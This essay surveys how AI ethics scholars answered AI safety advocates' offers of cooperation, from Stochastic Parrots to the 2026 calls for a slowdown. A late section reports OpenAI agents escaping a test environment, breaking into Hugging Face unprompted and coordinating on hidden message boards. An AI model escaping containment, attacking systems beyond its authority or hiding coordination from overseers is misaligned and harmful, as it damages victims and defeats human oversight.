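# How AI ethics scholars have answered AI safety advocates' offers of common cause

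## The two research communities and what safety advocates offered

AI ethics and AI safety are research fields that both study the harm artificial intelligence does or might do to people. Ethics scholars study fairness, accountability, transparency and the harm caused by systems already in use. Safety researchers study how to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control of more advanced systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two were one field until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers the remark exaggerated but regrets that it is not further from the truth.

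Since about 2019, some people in or close to the AI safety community have tried to end its quarrel with AI ethics scholars. They have proposed that both groups treat present and future harms as parts of one problem, or at least act on them together. Ethics scholars have given very different answers. Whether an answer was reasonable depends a good deal on the offer, and the offers differed more than the phrase "common cause" suggests.

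### What each community studies, and who pays for it

An ethics scholar might measure how much worse a commercial program classifies the faces of darker-skinned women, or trace how a tax office used risk scores to select families it then accused of fraud. Häggström's list of the field's concerns also includes deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy large models consume. The main venues are two academic conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the field's origins to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology.

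Safety researchers mainly ask what happens once AI systems become capable enough to compete with humanity for control. Their central technical question is the *alignment problem*, or how to make sure that such a system pursues goals compatible with human values. The worst risk they consider is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of this work has appeared in books, preprints, institute reports and online forums rather than the usual academic channels. For example, of the twelve works on a reading list that safety advocates attached to a 2023 open letter, four are books and at least four are preprints. Two come from FAccT and AIES, one of them a paper on present-day AI as a contributor to existential risk, so the two communities' venues were never fully separate.

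Much of the safety side draws on two ideas from moral philosophy. *Effective altruism* is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per unit of money or effort. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. An expected-value calculation links these ideas to AI. Suppose the future could hold a trillion lives. An action that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives in expectation (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), which few charities could match. One can object that nobody can estimate such probabilities, or that we owe more to people who exist than to people who might. One can also worry about AI without being a longtermist. Häggström observes that many estimates of when AI might become critically dangerous have shrunk from decades to single-digit years, and on those estimates most of the people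 at risk are already alive. He would therefore drop the usual labels "near-term" and "long-term".

Effective altruists supplied much of the early money for safety research. Their best-known grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, prioritized risks from advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote its explanation that, other things being equal, it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people, and more deeply. Ethics scholars work mostly in universities, non-profit institutes such as AI Now, and ethics teams inside technology companies, so their money comes from research budgets, foundations and sometimes the firms they study. Technology companies now fund a good deal of safety research too.

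All of this describes tendencies. Bristow and colleagues warn that "ethics" and "alignment", as used in public debate, are stereotypes, and that many researchers hold views from both columns or from neither. They still think some of the differences are real. The largest is that safety researchers generally expect people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond anybody's control, while ethics scholars generally give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. The two communities also differ in their values. Safety research leans towards a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, whereas ethics research leans towards concern for those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Anyone offering common cause has to find a way around both differences or persuade people that they matter less than they seem to.

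### Three events

The first event was a dispute at Google over a research paper. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) criticised the race towards ever larger language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The title compares such models to parrots that string words together by statistical likelihood, without understanding. The paper recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs first, curate and document their training data instead of taking in everything on the web, and explore research directions other than building larger models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, fell out with the company over the paper and left in December 2020. She says that Google fired her; Google maintained that she had resigned. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who is credited on the paper as "Shmargaret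 Shmitchell". In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the influence of large technology companies. Many ethics scholars concluded that people could lose their jobs for criticising present systems, and they had this in mind when safety advocates later gained public attention alongside technology executives.

The second event was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, but they also asked for measures that many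 ethics scholars support, including independent audits, legal liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic content and new regulators. The first work in the letter's notes is the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors published a critical reply within days.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, a signed statement of twenty-two words. Its signatories wanted governments and the public everywhere to treat possible extinction from AI as a priority, as they would nuclear war or a pandemic. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that they had kept the statement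 short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. In the press release the Center added that it was crucial to address the harms that people already feel. The sentence that people signed and newspapers printed did not include this point, so an ethics scholar who knew only that sentence would have found no offer of common cause in it.

Both texts drew angry responses. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, say the list of experts who attacked the texts is very long, and name Gebru, Emily Bender, Safiya Umoja Noble, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji. But by then, offers of common cause had been in print for several years.

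### Repairing the concepts

The oldest kind of offer is based on the view that the two groups quarrel partly because they describe their differences badly. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed distinguishing instead between "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Ethics scholars and safety advocates would then both be societalists. Baum wanted societalists to change the norms of AI research so that more researchers care about consequences, support technical work that makes both present and future systems safer, and back policies that address both.

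A year later Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division into two camps a mistake. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so this offer came fairly clearly from the safety side. They argue that each group can gain from the other. Those who worry about the long term should attend to present issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people settle on now could shape long-term outcomes. Those who work on present issues could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh present this as an exchange between equals, but ethics scholars would get help with their own work, while safety advocates are asked to care about that work because of its effect on long-term outcomes.

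Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Whittlestone, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, took the repair furthest. They went through published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that writers were running together four separate questions:

1. Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
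2. Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
3. Certainty: does it concern well-understood problems or speculative ones?
4. Extremity: does it concern effects of every size, or chiefly the very large ones?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree. Separating the first two, how capable a system is and how far off its effects are, reveals a research area that the old labels hide, the long-term effects of present systems. One question in this area is whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could become inequalities that nobody can later reverse. Neither camp had given that question much attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone place AI Now, a research institute on the social effects of AI, among those who study the immediate effects of current systems. They place Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI among those who study the long-term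 effects of systems at every level of capability. They say that most of their own work lies in the neglected area, so they fit awkwardly in either camp.

They also show how the labels lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out that his case never assumed it would come soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether anybody could do useful work on the problem today.

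This kind of offer requires little of ethics scholars, and no joint statement or public alliance. Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers on all sides to specify what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", to state the assumptions beneath their priorities, and to find out why others have different ones. In return they promise less hostility, more coherent research agendas and a better view of neglected problems. The weakness is in their diagnosis. Clearer concepts help where people misunderstand one another, and the case of Etzioni and Bostrom shows that they sometimes do. But none of the four questions concerns who funds the research, who gains from a prediction of superhuman AI, or whom a scholar has cause to distrust, so somebody could answer all four clearly and still want nothing to do with the other side.

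### Agreeing on measures and leaving the reasons open

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) assumed that some disagreement would remain and asked how much cooperation was possible anyway. Charlotte Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas worked at the same Cambridge centre as ÓhÉigeartaigh. From constitutional law they borrowed the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people settle on a practical measure and leave open the theory that would justify it. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments could accept despite having incompatible ideas of what a right is. In John Rawls's similar idea of an *overlapping consensus*, people with different moral and religious doctrines arrive at the same principles of justice, each from within their own doctrine.

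Stix and Maas set two conditions for putting a deep disagreement aside. The disagreement must look intractable, either because no decisive answer is likely soon or because the parties lack the time to argue it through, and the parties must share an urgent practical problem. If both conditions hold, the parties look for a specific measure that each can support for its own reasons, and write it down precisely enough for someone to carry out.

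An ethics scholar and a safety advocate could support the same law on mandatory audits for different reasons. They disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control, and no experiment will settle the matter before the legislature votes. Meanwhile, companies are releasing systems that no outsider has examined. The ethics scholar wants audits because outside auditors found bias in commercial facial recognition. The safety advocate wants them because an auditor might catch a model that can copy itself or evade its overseers. Together they could draft a rule that requires an independent auditor to get access to each system before release, run a listed set of tests and publish the results. A regulator may block a system that fails. The rule states neither party's reason, so both can testify for it without pretending to have changed their minds.

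The example also shows that such an agreement may break down over which systems must be audited. A safety advocate will be inclined to choose the largest models, measured, say, by the computing power used to train them. An ethics scholar will want to choose by use, such as hiring, policing and welfare, because a risk-scoring program that ruins thousands of families can be tiny compared with GPT-4. If a legislature had money for only one kind of audit, the two would have to return to the question they had put aside.

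Stix and Maas anticipated such problems. They call incompletely theorized agreements brittle, because nobody has explored the limits of the common ground, and a stopgap that might cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They worry even more about vague agreements. A declaration that developers should ensure responsible AI, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests, only looks like an agreement, and it leaves both parties with less honest debate and no policy. They also concede that the proposal takes a side, because anyone who recommends it has already judged that AI policy is urgent and the deeper dispute intractable.

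They list fairly concrete areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and protection of citizens against systems that steer what they see and believe. Ethics scholars would restrict such systems because they object to surveillance and manipulation now, and longtermists would restrict them because they fear that some future government could use them to fix its values in place permanently.

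Stix and Maas offer three precedents for the claim that a community gains influence over policy by working together. Nanotechnology researchers split publicly in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles held to a common position and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. These examples prove little, because Stix and Maas chose cases that fit the claim and did not look for divided communities that got their way or united ones that failed.

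This offer gives ethics scholars more than conceptual repair does, but it also requires more of them. They can keep all their premises and gain allies for measures they already want. In return, they must join the "united front" that Stix and Maas think policymakers respond to. A scholar who believes that talk of extinction misleads the public may gladly support the audit law but still hesitate to lend her standing to a safety advocate testifying beside her. The Future of Life Institute made a similar offer in October 2023, when it issued a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, supporting three specific US policies against both current and future harms.

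### The charge of a false dichotomy

After the extinction statement, the argument moved into the newspapers and became blunter. Brauner and Chan, both doctoral researchers, had volunteered to help draft the statement and gather signatures. In their TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they replied to the complaint they had heard most often, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They called the choice between present harms and future risks a false dichotomy, arguing that both have the same root causes.

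Brauner and Chan name two causes of harm from AI: nobody knows how to design systems that reliably do what their designers intend, and companies compete under pressure with little accountability. For the first, they cite an American health algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most but used past spending as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. For the second, they cite Microsoft's hurried release of a Bing chatbot that threatened users, and the Dutch tax administration, which used risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of families. They think more capable systems built by the same methods under the same pressures could fail in the same ways, with far worse results. They compare the situation to climate policy, where governments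 have to address today's air pollution and the storms of later decades together.

They derive four measures from the shared causes: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, meaningful human control over critical decisions, and a shift of money from making systems more capable to making them safer and studying their social effects. That shift would include much more public funding for researchers outside industry, which is a real inducement because many ethics scholars would receive some of it.

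In return, Brauner and Chan want ethics scholars to drop the charge of distraction, which is a larger request than it looks. The argument about common causes is strongest for competition and weak accountability, where the Dutch case resembles the feared future case. It is weaker for the health algorithm, which predicted spending, as it was built to do. One can describe the result as a failure to make a machine behave as intended, but an ethics scholar would more likely say that unequal medicine produced unequal data, and that better control over the machine would have left the inequality in place. Brauner and Chan do mention institutional racism, but they treat the fault to repair as one of design. A reader who thinks the fault is social has to accept much of the safety side's picture before the two problems become one.

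### A political coalition

The most ambitious offer came some weeks before the extinction statement. Soon after GPT-4 was released in March 2023, a safety advocate who mainly studied the politics of solar geoengineering argued that the two groups should form a broad political alliance against the leading AI companies. Earlier proposals had mostly sought narrower cooperation. The advocate attributed all the harms to one cause, which was that a handful of firms, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, could make decisions affecting everyone without being accountable to anyone.

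The argument is that AI firms are putting the public at risk and should be restrained, whichever group is right about the technology. If language models are only stochastic parrots, the pursuit of human-level AI is an excuse for firms to push unreliable systems into hospitals, courts and offices, and the hype adds to their power. If superintelligence is close, the same firms are risking everyone's life. The two groups can therefore keep disagreeing about the science while they pursue three political aims: slowing or halting the riskiest research, deflating the hype, and bringing the companies under public scrutiny. The suggested means include competition law, liability, copyright suits, control of computing hardware and protest.

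This offer concedes more to ethics scholars than any other. Its proposer grants that they were right about the source of the danger, that they have been better than safety advocates at debunking hype, and that safety advocates may have sped up AI development. Safety advocates would bring the coalition urgency, public attention and a readiness to regulate research before a product exists. In return, ethics scholars would have to stop mocking the other side, set aside what the proposer admits are serious personal and ethical grievances, and campaign for limits on research towards human-level AI, which some of them regard as a fantasy. One objection from the safety side is that people in large alliances reason less well because they avoid saying things their allies would find strange.

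The proposal named OpenAI and DeepMind as the opponents, but soon afterwards, in May, the heads of both companies signed the extinction statement. An ethics scholar who compared the two texts could fairly ask whether safety advocates wanted to fight these companies or make joint statements with them, and the advocates themselves were divided. Attempts to build a wide alliance have continued since that spring, including the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

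### Three kinds of answer

Ethics scholars' answers fall into three groups. *Reciprocation* means accepting that the two sets of concerns belong together and building research or institutions on that basis. *Pragmatic distance* means supporting particular measures alongside safety advocates without accepting their premises or a shared identity. *Refusal* means rejecting the offer because the scholar finds its premises, its terms or the people making it unacceptable.

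Disbelief in existential risk is not by itself a refusal, because Stix and Maas never asked anyone to believe in it, and a complete sceptic can accept their offer in full. Silence is not a refusal either, since most researchers in both fields have never replied to any of these proposals. Some positions fit partly into more than one group, such as the one AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, takes in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously alongside current ones, which is most of what Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had hoped for. But it objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while capable models already need governing, and it keeps its own work on the present and the near future.

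A scholar may respond differently to different offers. She could use Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions in her own papers, testify for an audit law beside somebody from the Center for AI Safety, reject Brauner and Chan's account of root causes, and decline to join any coalition that includes people she holds responsible for the harms she studies. These responses would be consistent, because accepting each of the four offers would require something different of her.

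## Scholars who refused, and their reasons

The 2023 pause letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper first in its notes, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the paper's four listed authors, declined to support the letter. In a joint reply published on 31 March 2023 through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with a number of its recommendations, such as watermarks that distinguish synthetic media from real, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021.

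### The reply to the pause letter

The four did not set out their argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI systems harm people because of what people and companies do with them.
2. Regulators should therefore concentrate on those acts. They should require transparency, hold builders accountable and prevent exploitative labour practices.
3. The letter directs attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and addresses none of the harms already under way.
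4. Describing software as a mind exaggerates its abilities, leads people to trust its output, and moves the blame for harm from the builders to the machine.
5. The letter's good recommendations do not make up for this.

The four go too far in claiming that the letter addresses none of the current harms. They name three: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter's call for watermarks, which the four had just praised, addresses synthetic media. They are right about workers and stolen data, which the letter doesn't mention.

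The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which the four support only by saying that hype "overshadowed" the recommendations. Stix and Maas would have advised them to back the measures and leave the reasons open. That advice suits a law better than an open letter, because people who sign a letter also put their names to its reasons. A scholar who wanted every measure in the letter could still reasonably decline to sign a text about digital minds. The four also made demands, including that companies disclose their training data and model designs, and nothing in the reply would stop a safety advocate from supporting these.

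They also objected to who would decide. They agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, but they did not want academics enjoying an "AI summer" to make them either. They wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering model outputs, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. Even a well-drafted agreement between two groups of researchers would leave all these people out.

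The four added that the academics in question are largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Many signatories were academics without industry posts, and the four gave no evidence about who funded whose research. Professors can depend on company grants without working for a company, but one would expect that dependence to make them less willing to demand that the companies halt their main line of research.

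### Whether there was ever a schism

By the summer of 2023, journalists were writing about a split between the two communities. In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender (2023) rejected the word "schism" because it implies that the two groups were once united, and she argues that they never were. If she is right, safety advocates who speak of reconciliation have misdescribed their offer, since there is no earlier unity to restore.

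Publication records fit her view fairly well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzes 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and finds that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But the analysis begins too late to show how the communities started, and the paper itself calls the pattern a "schism". Bristow and colleagues describe the two as "overlapping communities", which is hard to reconcile with complete separation.

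Whether the two groups were ever united matters less than either side tends to suppose. The governments that accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had never been one body, yet they agreed on it. Bender's point that the two groups have no shared past weakens sentimental appeals to reunite them, but not practical offers to work together.

### The systems lack the claimed abilities

Scholars who refuse have relied on four reasons, any of which a person could hold without the others. The most basic concerns the technology itself. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call the evidence for the scenarios of doom "thin" and perhaps "nonexistent". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) reprint the passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*.

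The fuller case is in an encyclopedia article, Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess or translate are separate systems, and a single name for all of them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. About language models her argument is more specific:

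1. A language model represents how word forms are distributed in text, and repeatedly outputs a likely next word.
2. Claims that such a model can reason are extrapolations from its scores on benchmarks, which are finite sets of test questions.
3. Good scores support a claim about an ability only if somebody has a theory of how the system produces the right answers.
4. Nobody has supplied such a theory.

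On this argument the claims about reasoning are unsupported, and so are forecasts of catastrophe that depend on them.

Bender is right that benchmark scores mislead people, for instance when the questions were in a model's training data. Her remark about separate systems is true of protein prediction and chess engines, but less so of a chatbot, since the same model translates, summarises and writes computer code. The demand for a theory seems too strict. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked decades before anybody explained how, because it kept relieving pain in new patients. There is still good reason to want a theory, because we could learn more from it about cases that nobody has tried.

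Researchers can also show that a system is dangerous without showing that it reasons. A program that guesses passwords can empty a bank account without understanding what a password is. To dismiss a danger, a sceptic has to show that the system cannot do the harmful thing, and defining intelligence will not settle that.

Researchers outside this circle share some of the disbelief. Sara Hooker, who worked at Google and co-founded Adaption, says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction is largely not a credible risk, though she considers misinformation a serious one. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligent AI but thinks the attempt can still do damage. Either could still accept an offer like Stix and Maas's, which does not depend on belief in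 superintelligence.

### Warnings as advertising

*The AI Con* describes people who fear AI ("doomers") and people who promote it ("boosters") as two sides of the same coin. The argument built on this image has three premises:

1. Doomers and boosters both tell the public that autonomous and very powerful AI is inevitable.
2. Customers and investors pay more for a product they believe to be very powerful.
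3. An ethics scholar who joins in the warnings spreads that belief.

If so, she helps to sell the products she criticises, whatever she intends. Bender often goes further and says the companies intend this. When El Español asked her in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes and explained that the fantasy makes people think the companies have a super-technology they had better buy soon. She had told the BBC in May, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), that the warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

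The word "inevitable" fits company executives better than campaigners, because anyone who asks governments to ban a technology believes that governments can stop it. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, called in September 2026 for an immediate pause in AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Such a call would be an unlikely way to promote AI.

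Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives a more commercial reply. It concedes that a product that might kill everyone could sound too powerful to do without. But it argues that the warnings would be a "massive failure" as marketing, because politicians respond with hearings and proposals for pauses just when the companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. This makes a deliberate marketing strategy less likely, at least where employees speak against their own firms. It does not show how the warnings affect sales, and neither Bender nor Big Technology offers figures.

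The advertising argument gives a scholar good reason to be careful about how she describes a system, and to refuse a joint statement that reads like a product announcement. But even if the warnings raise sales, the system could still be dangerous, just as burglary is a real risk even though alarm makers profit from talk of it.

### Who answers for the machine

The third reason concerns blame. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", the four authors wrote in the DAIR reply. Spelled out, the argument is this:

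1. Only people and organisations can answer for harm, because a program cannot pay damages or go to prison.
2. When commentators describe a program as a mind with its own aims, the public begins to see the program as the culprit.
3. The builder then escapes some of the blame.
4. Ethics scholars should therefore not join people who describe programs in this way.

Hardly anyone on the safety side disputes the first premise. The pause letter called for legal liability for harm caused by AI. Saying that a machine may do things nobody planned does not excuse its builder. English law makes the keeper of a tiger liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful, because tigers are dangerous whatever the keeper intends. A legislator who believed that AI systems could act unpredictably might well choose the same rule for their makers.

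The second and third premises still raise the factual question of whether talk of autonomous machines lets companies escape responsibility in practice. If it does, ethics scholars should object to that language, but they would still have common ground with any safety advocate who wants the companies held liable.

### The ideology behind the offer

The remaining reason is the ideology behind the offer. In their reply, the four authors called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and linked the Future of Life Institute to a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Gebru had already attacked effective altruism's influence on AI research in a 2022 essay for WIRED. She and the philosopher Émile Torres made the full argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024).

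The name is an acronym for seven sets of ideas that, in the words of a popular guide, Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, are "interlocking". They are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians and cosmists all look forward, in different ways, to technology that will remake human beings or surpass them. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of a largely online community devoted to better reasoning. As a case against common cause, the argument runs:

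1. People who held these ideas did much to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outdoes humans at most tasks, a goal of the field.
2. The ideas are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist among those who hold them.
3. Those who offer common cause in the name of "safety" belong to the same movement.
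4. A scholar who studies discrimination should not lend her name to it.

Even if the history is entirely correct, it does not settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were both committed eugenicists. Researchers use their methods to test whether facial recognition programs make more errors on darker skin, and the methods' origin does not make the results less sound. In a podcast episode on "AI 2027", a scenario in which advanced AI leads to catastrophe, Hanna and Bender introduce its five authors as affiliated with LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. Listeners learn something about whom the authors associate with, but they would have to examine the forecast itself to judge whether it is any good.

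Origins do matter in deciding whom to trust. TPR reports that Holden Karnofsky, who founded the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders. An ethics scholar may reasonably want to know about such ties before accepting an ally's account of which risks come first. But this is a reason for caution about particular people and organisations, not about everyone who signed the letter. As Häggström observed, a person can fear AI on behalf of people already alive.

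*The TESCREAL bundle* also makes an argument that doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. Engineers test a system against a description of its purpose. AGI has no such description, so nobody can say which tests it would have to pass to count as safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. A safety advocate who wants to stop the race to larger general models could accept all of this, even though the paper is best known as a case against alliance.

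### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. According to The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face without specific instructions to do so. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts a later investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

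Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". The company had thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership". She wrote that Hugging Face had in fact caught someone using bots to exploit security flaws, then discovered it was OpenAI. She would have expected someone to go to prison, but the press was discussing "rogue" models.

Bender and Hanna answered with ridicule. In August they devoted a podcast episode to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his claim that the singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress moves beyond human control, had already begun. In their September newsletter, Bender and colleagues recommended Eryk Salvaggio's article *Models Don't Go Rogue* as a corrective to the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

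The break-in counts most heavily against the claim about abilities. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in cyberattacks, explained in The National that the system had found previously unknown software bugs. The break-in happened on real computers, so Bender's objection to benchmarks does not apply, and sceptics can no longer say there is no evidence of uncontrolled, harmful behaviour. They can fairly answer that OpenAI was running a hacking test with inadequate containment, but that only explains why the agents had the opportunity to attack, and does not show that they lacked the ability.

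Scholars who deny that anybody is close to superintelligence can still do so after the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that security researchers judged it "noisy, old-school, and stoppable". An article in The Nation argues that the incidents refute those who dismiss AI risk, but it concedes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt that the incident was "more than 50%" of the way to an AI takeover. Her impression deserves some weight because she studied the evidence, but it is not a measurement. Scholars can no longer deny, however, that language models can run a long, coordinated attack that nobody ordered.

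The affair gives more support to the argument about blame. Reporters did write about models going rogue, much as the four authors had feared in 2023. Yet Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, made nearly the same complaint as Gebru in the same article. If a chemical company's product ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, he said, people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemical. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded to the news by calling for mandatory safety testing and incident disclosure. Alarm about escaping machines made him want to regulate the company, so the third premise, that the builder escapes blame, did not hold in his case.

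Altman's talk of partnership supports Gebru's description of OpenAI as using the news for advertising. But OpenAI did not make up the intrusion, since it had a victim who, by Gebru's own account, detected it.

### The calls for a slowdown

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow capability improvements when safeguards cannot keep pace. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

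Bender and colleagues called the alarm a "Doomerist tempest" and complained that policymakers who should know better were falling for Big Tech's narrative. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and expands on it, arguing that interviewers treat people from the industry as authorities, whether they promise utopia or doom, and put critics in the "sceptics box". This is a fair criticism of journalists, since Coxon's job at Anthropic gave him knowledge of what the company was doing but no special ability to predict extinction.

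Gebru gave her view in November to the journalist Gil Duran in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). She said that OpenAI and Anthropic were intensifying the rhetoric anyway, with share sales approaching and defence contracts to win, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. She called this "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". Her explanation is hard to test against the companies' behaviour, because it covers both using the warnings to prepare a share sale and using them to excuse not holding one.

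Gebru makes a better argument in the same interview. She hears a coded message in the warnings, that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they do not. Hooker raises a similar objection in NDTV's interview when she asks who gets to dictate who slows down. She worries that a few large companies will set the pace and expect everyone else to accept it. This complaint is about power rather than sales, and it would hold even if every executive were sincere and every warning true. Firms rarely promote a product by proposing to delay its successor, so the calls for a slowdown make it less plausible that the warnings are simply advertising. But they also strengthen the older demand that people outside the industry should decide.

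The break-in and the calls for a slowdown don't affect the argument from ideology, because an agent's actions on a server are not evidence about the history of longtermism. But in 2026 the offers came from different people. Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as a stage in the senator's "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. In September he then appeared at a conference beside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Sanders is a socialist critic of corporate power and does not come from the movements that Gebru and Torres describe. Scholars who turn him down therefore have to rely on the claim that the systems lack the abilities he fears, or object to his allies.

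None of this changed the minds of Gebru, Bender or Hanna, judging by their public statements that autumn. Gebru told CNN that hypothetical scenarios push existing problems such as algorithmic discrimination into the background, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. On 16 November, after many American voters had rejected new data centres in elections, the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accused leading Democrats of drawing closer to "AI safety" grifters. Amodei did report a change of mind. He had signed the extinction statement in 2023 but saw little sense in a slowdown then, because he thought that year's models could not yet act coherently as agents.

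## The charge that safety groups took over the word "safety"

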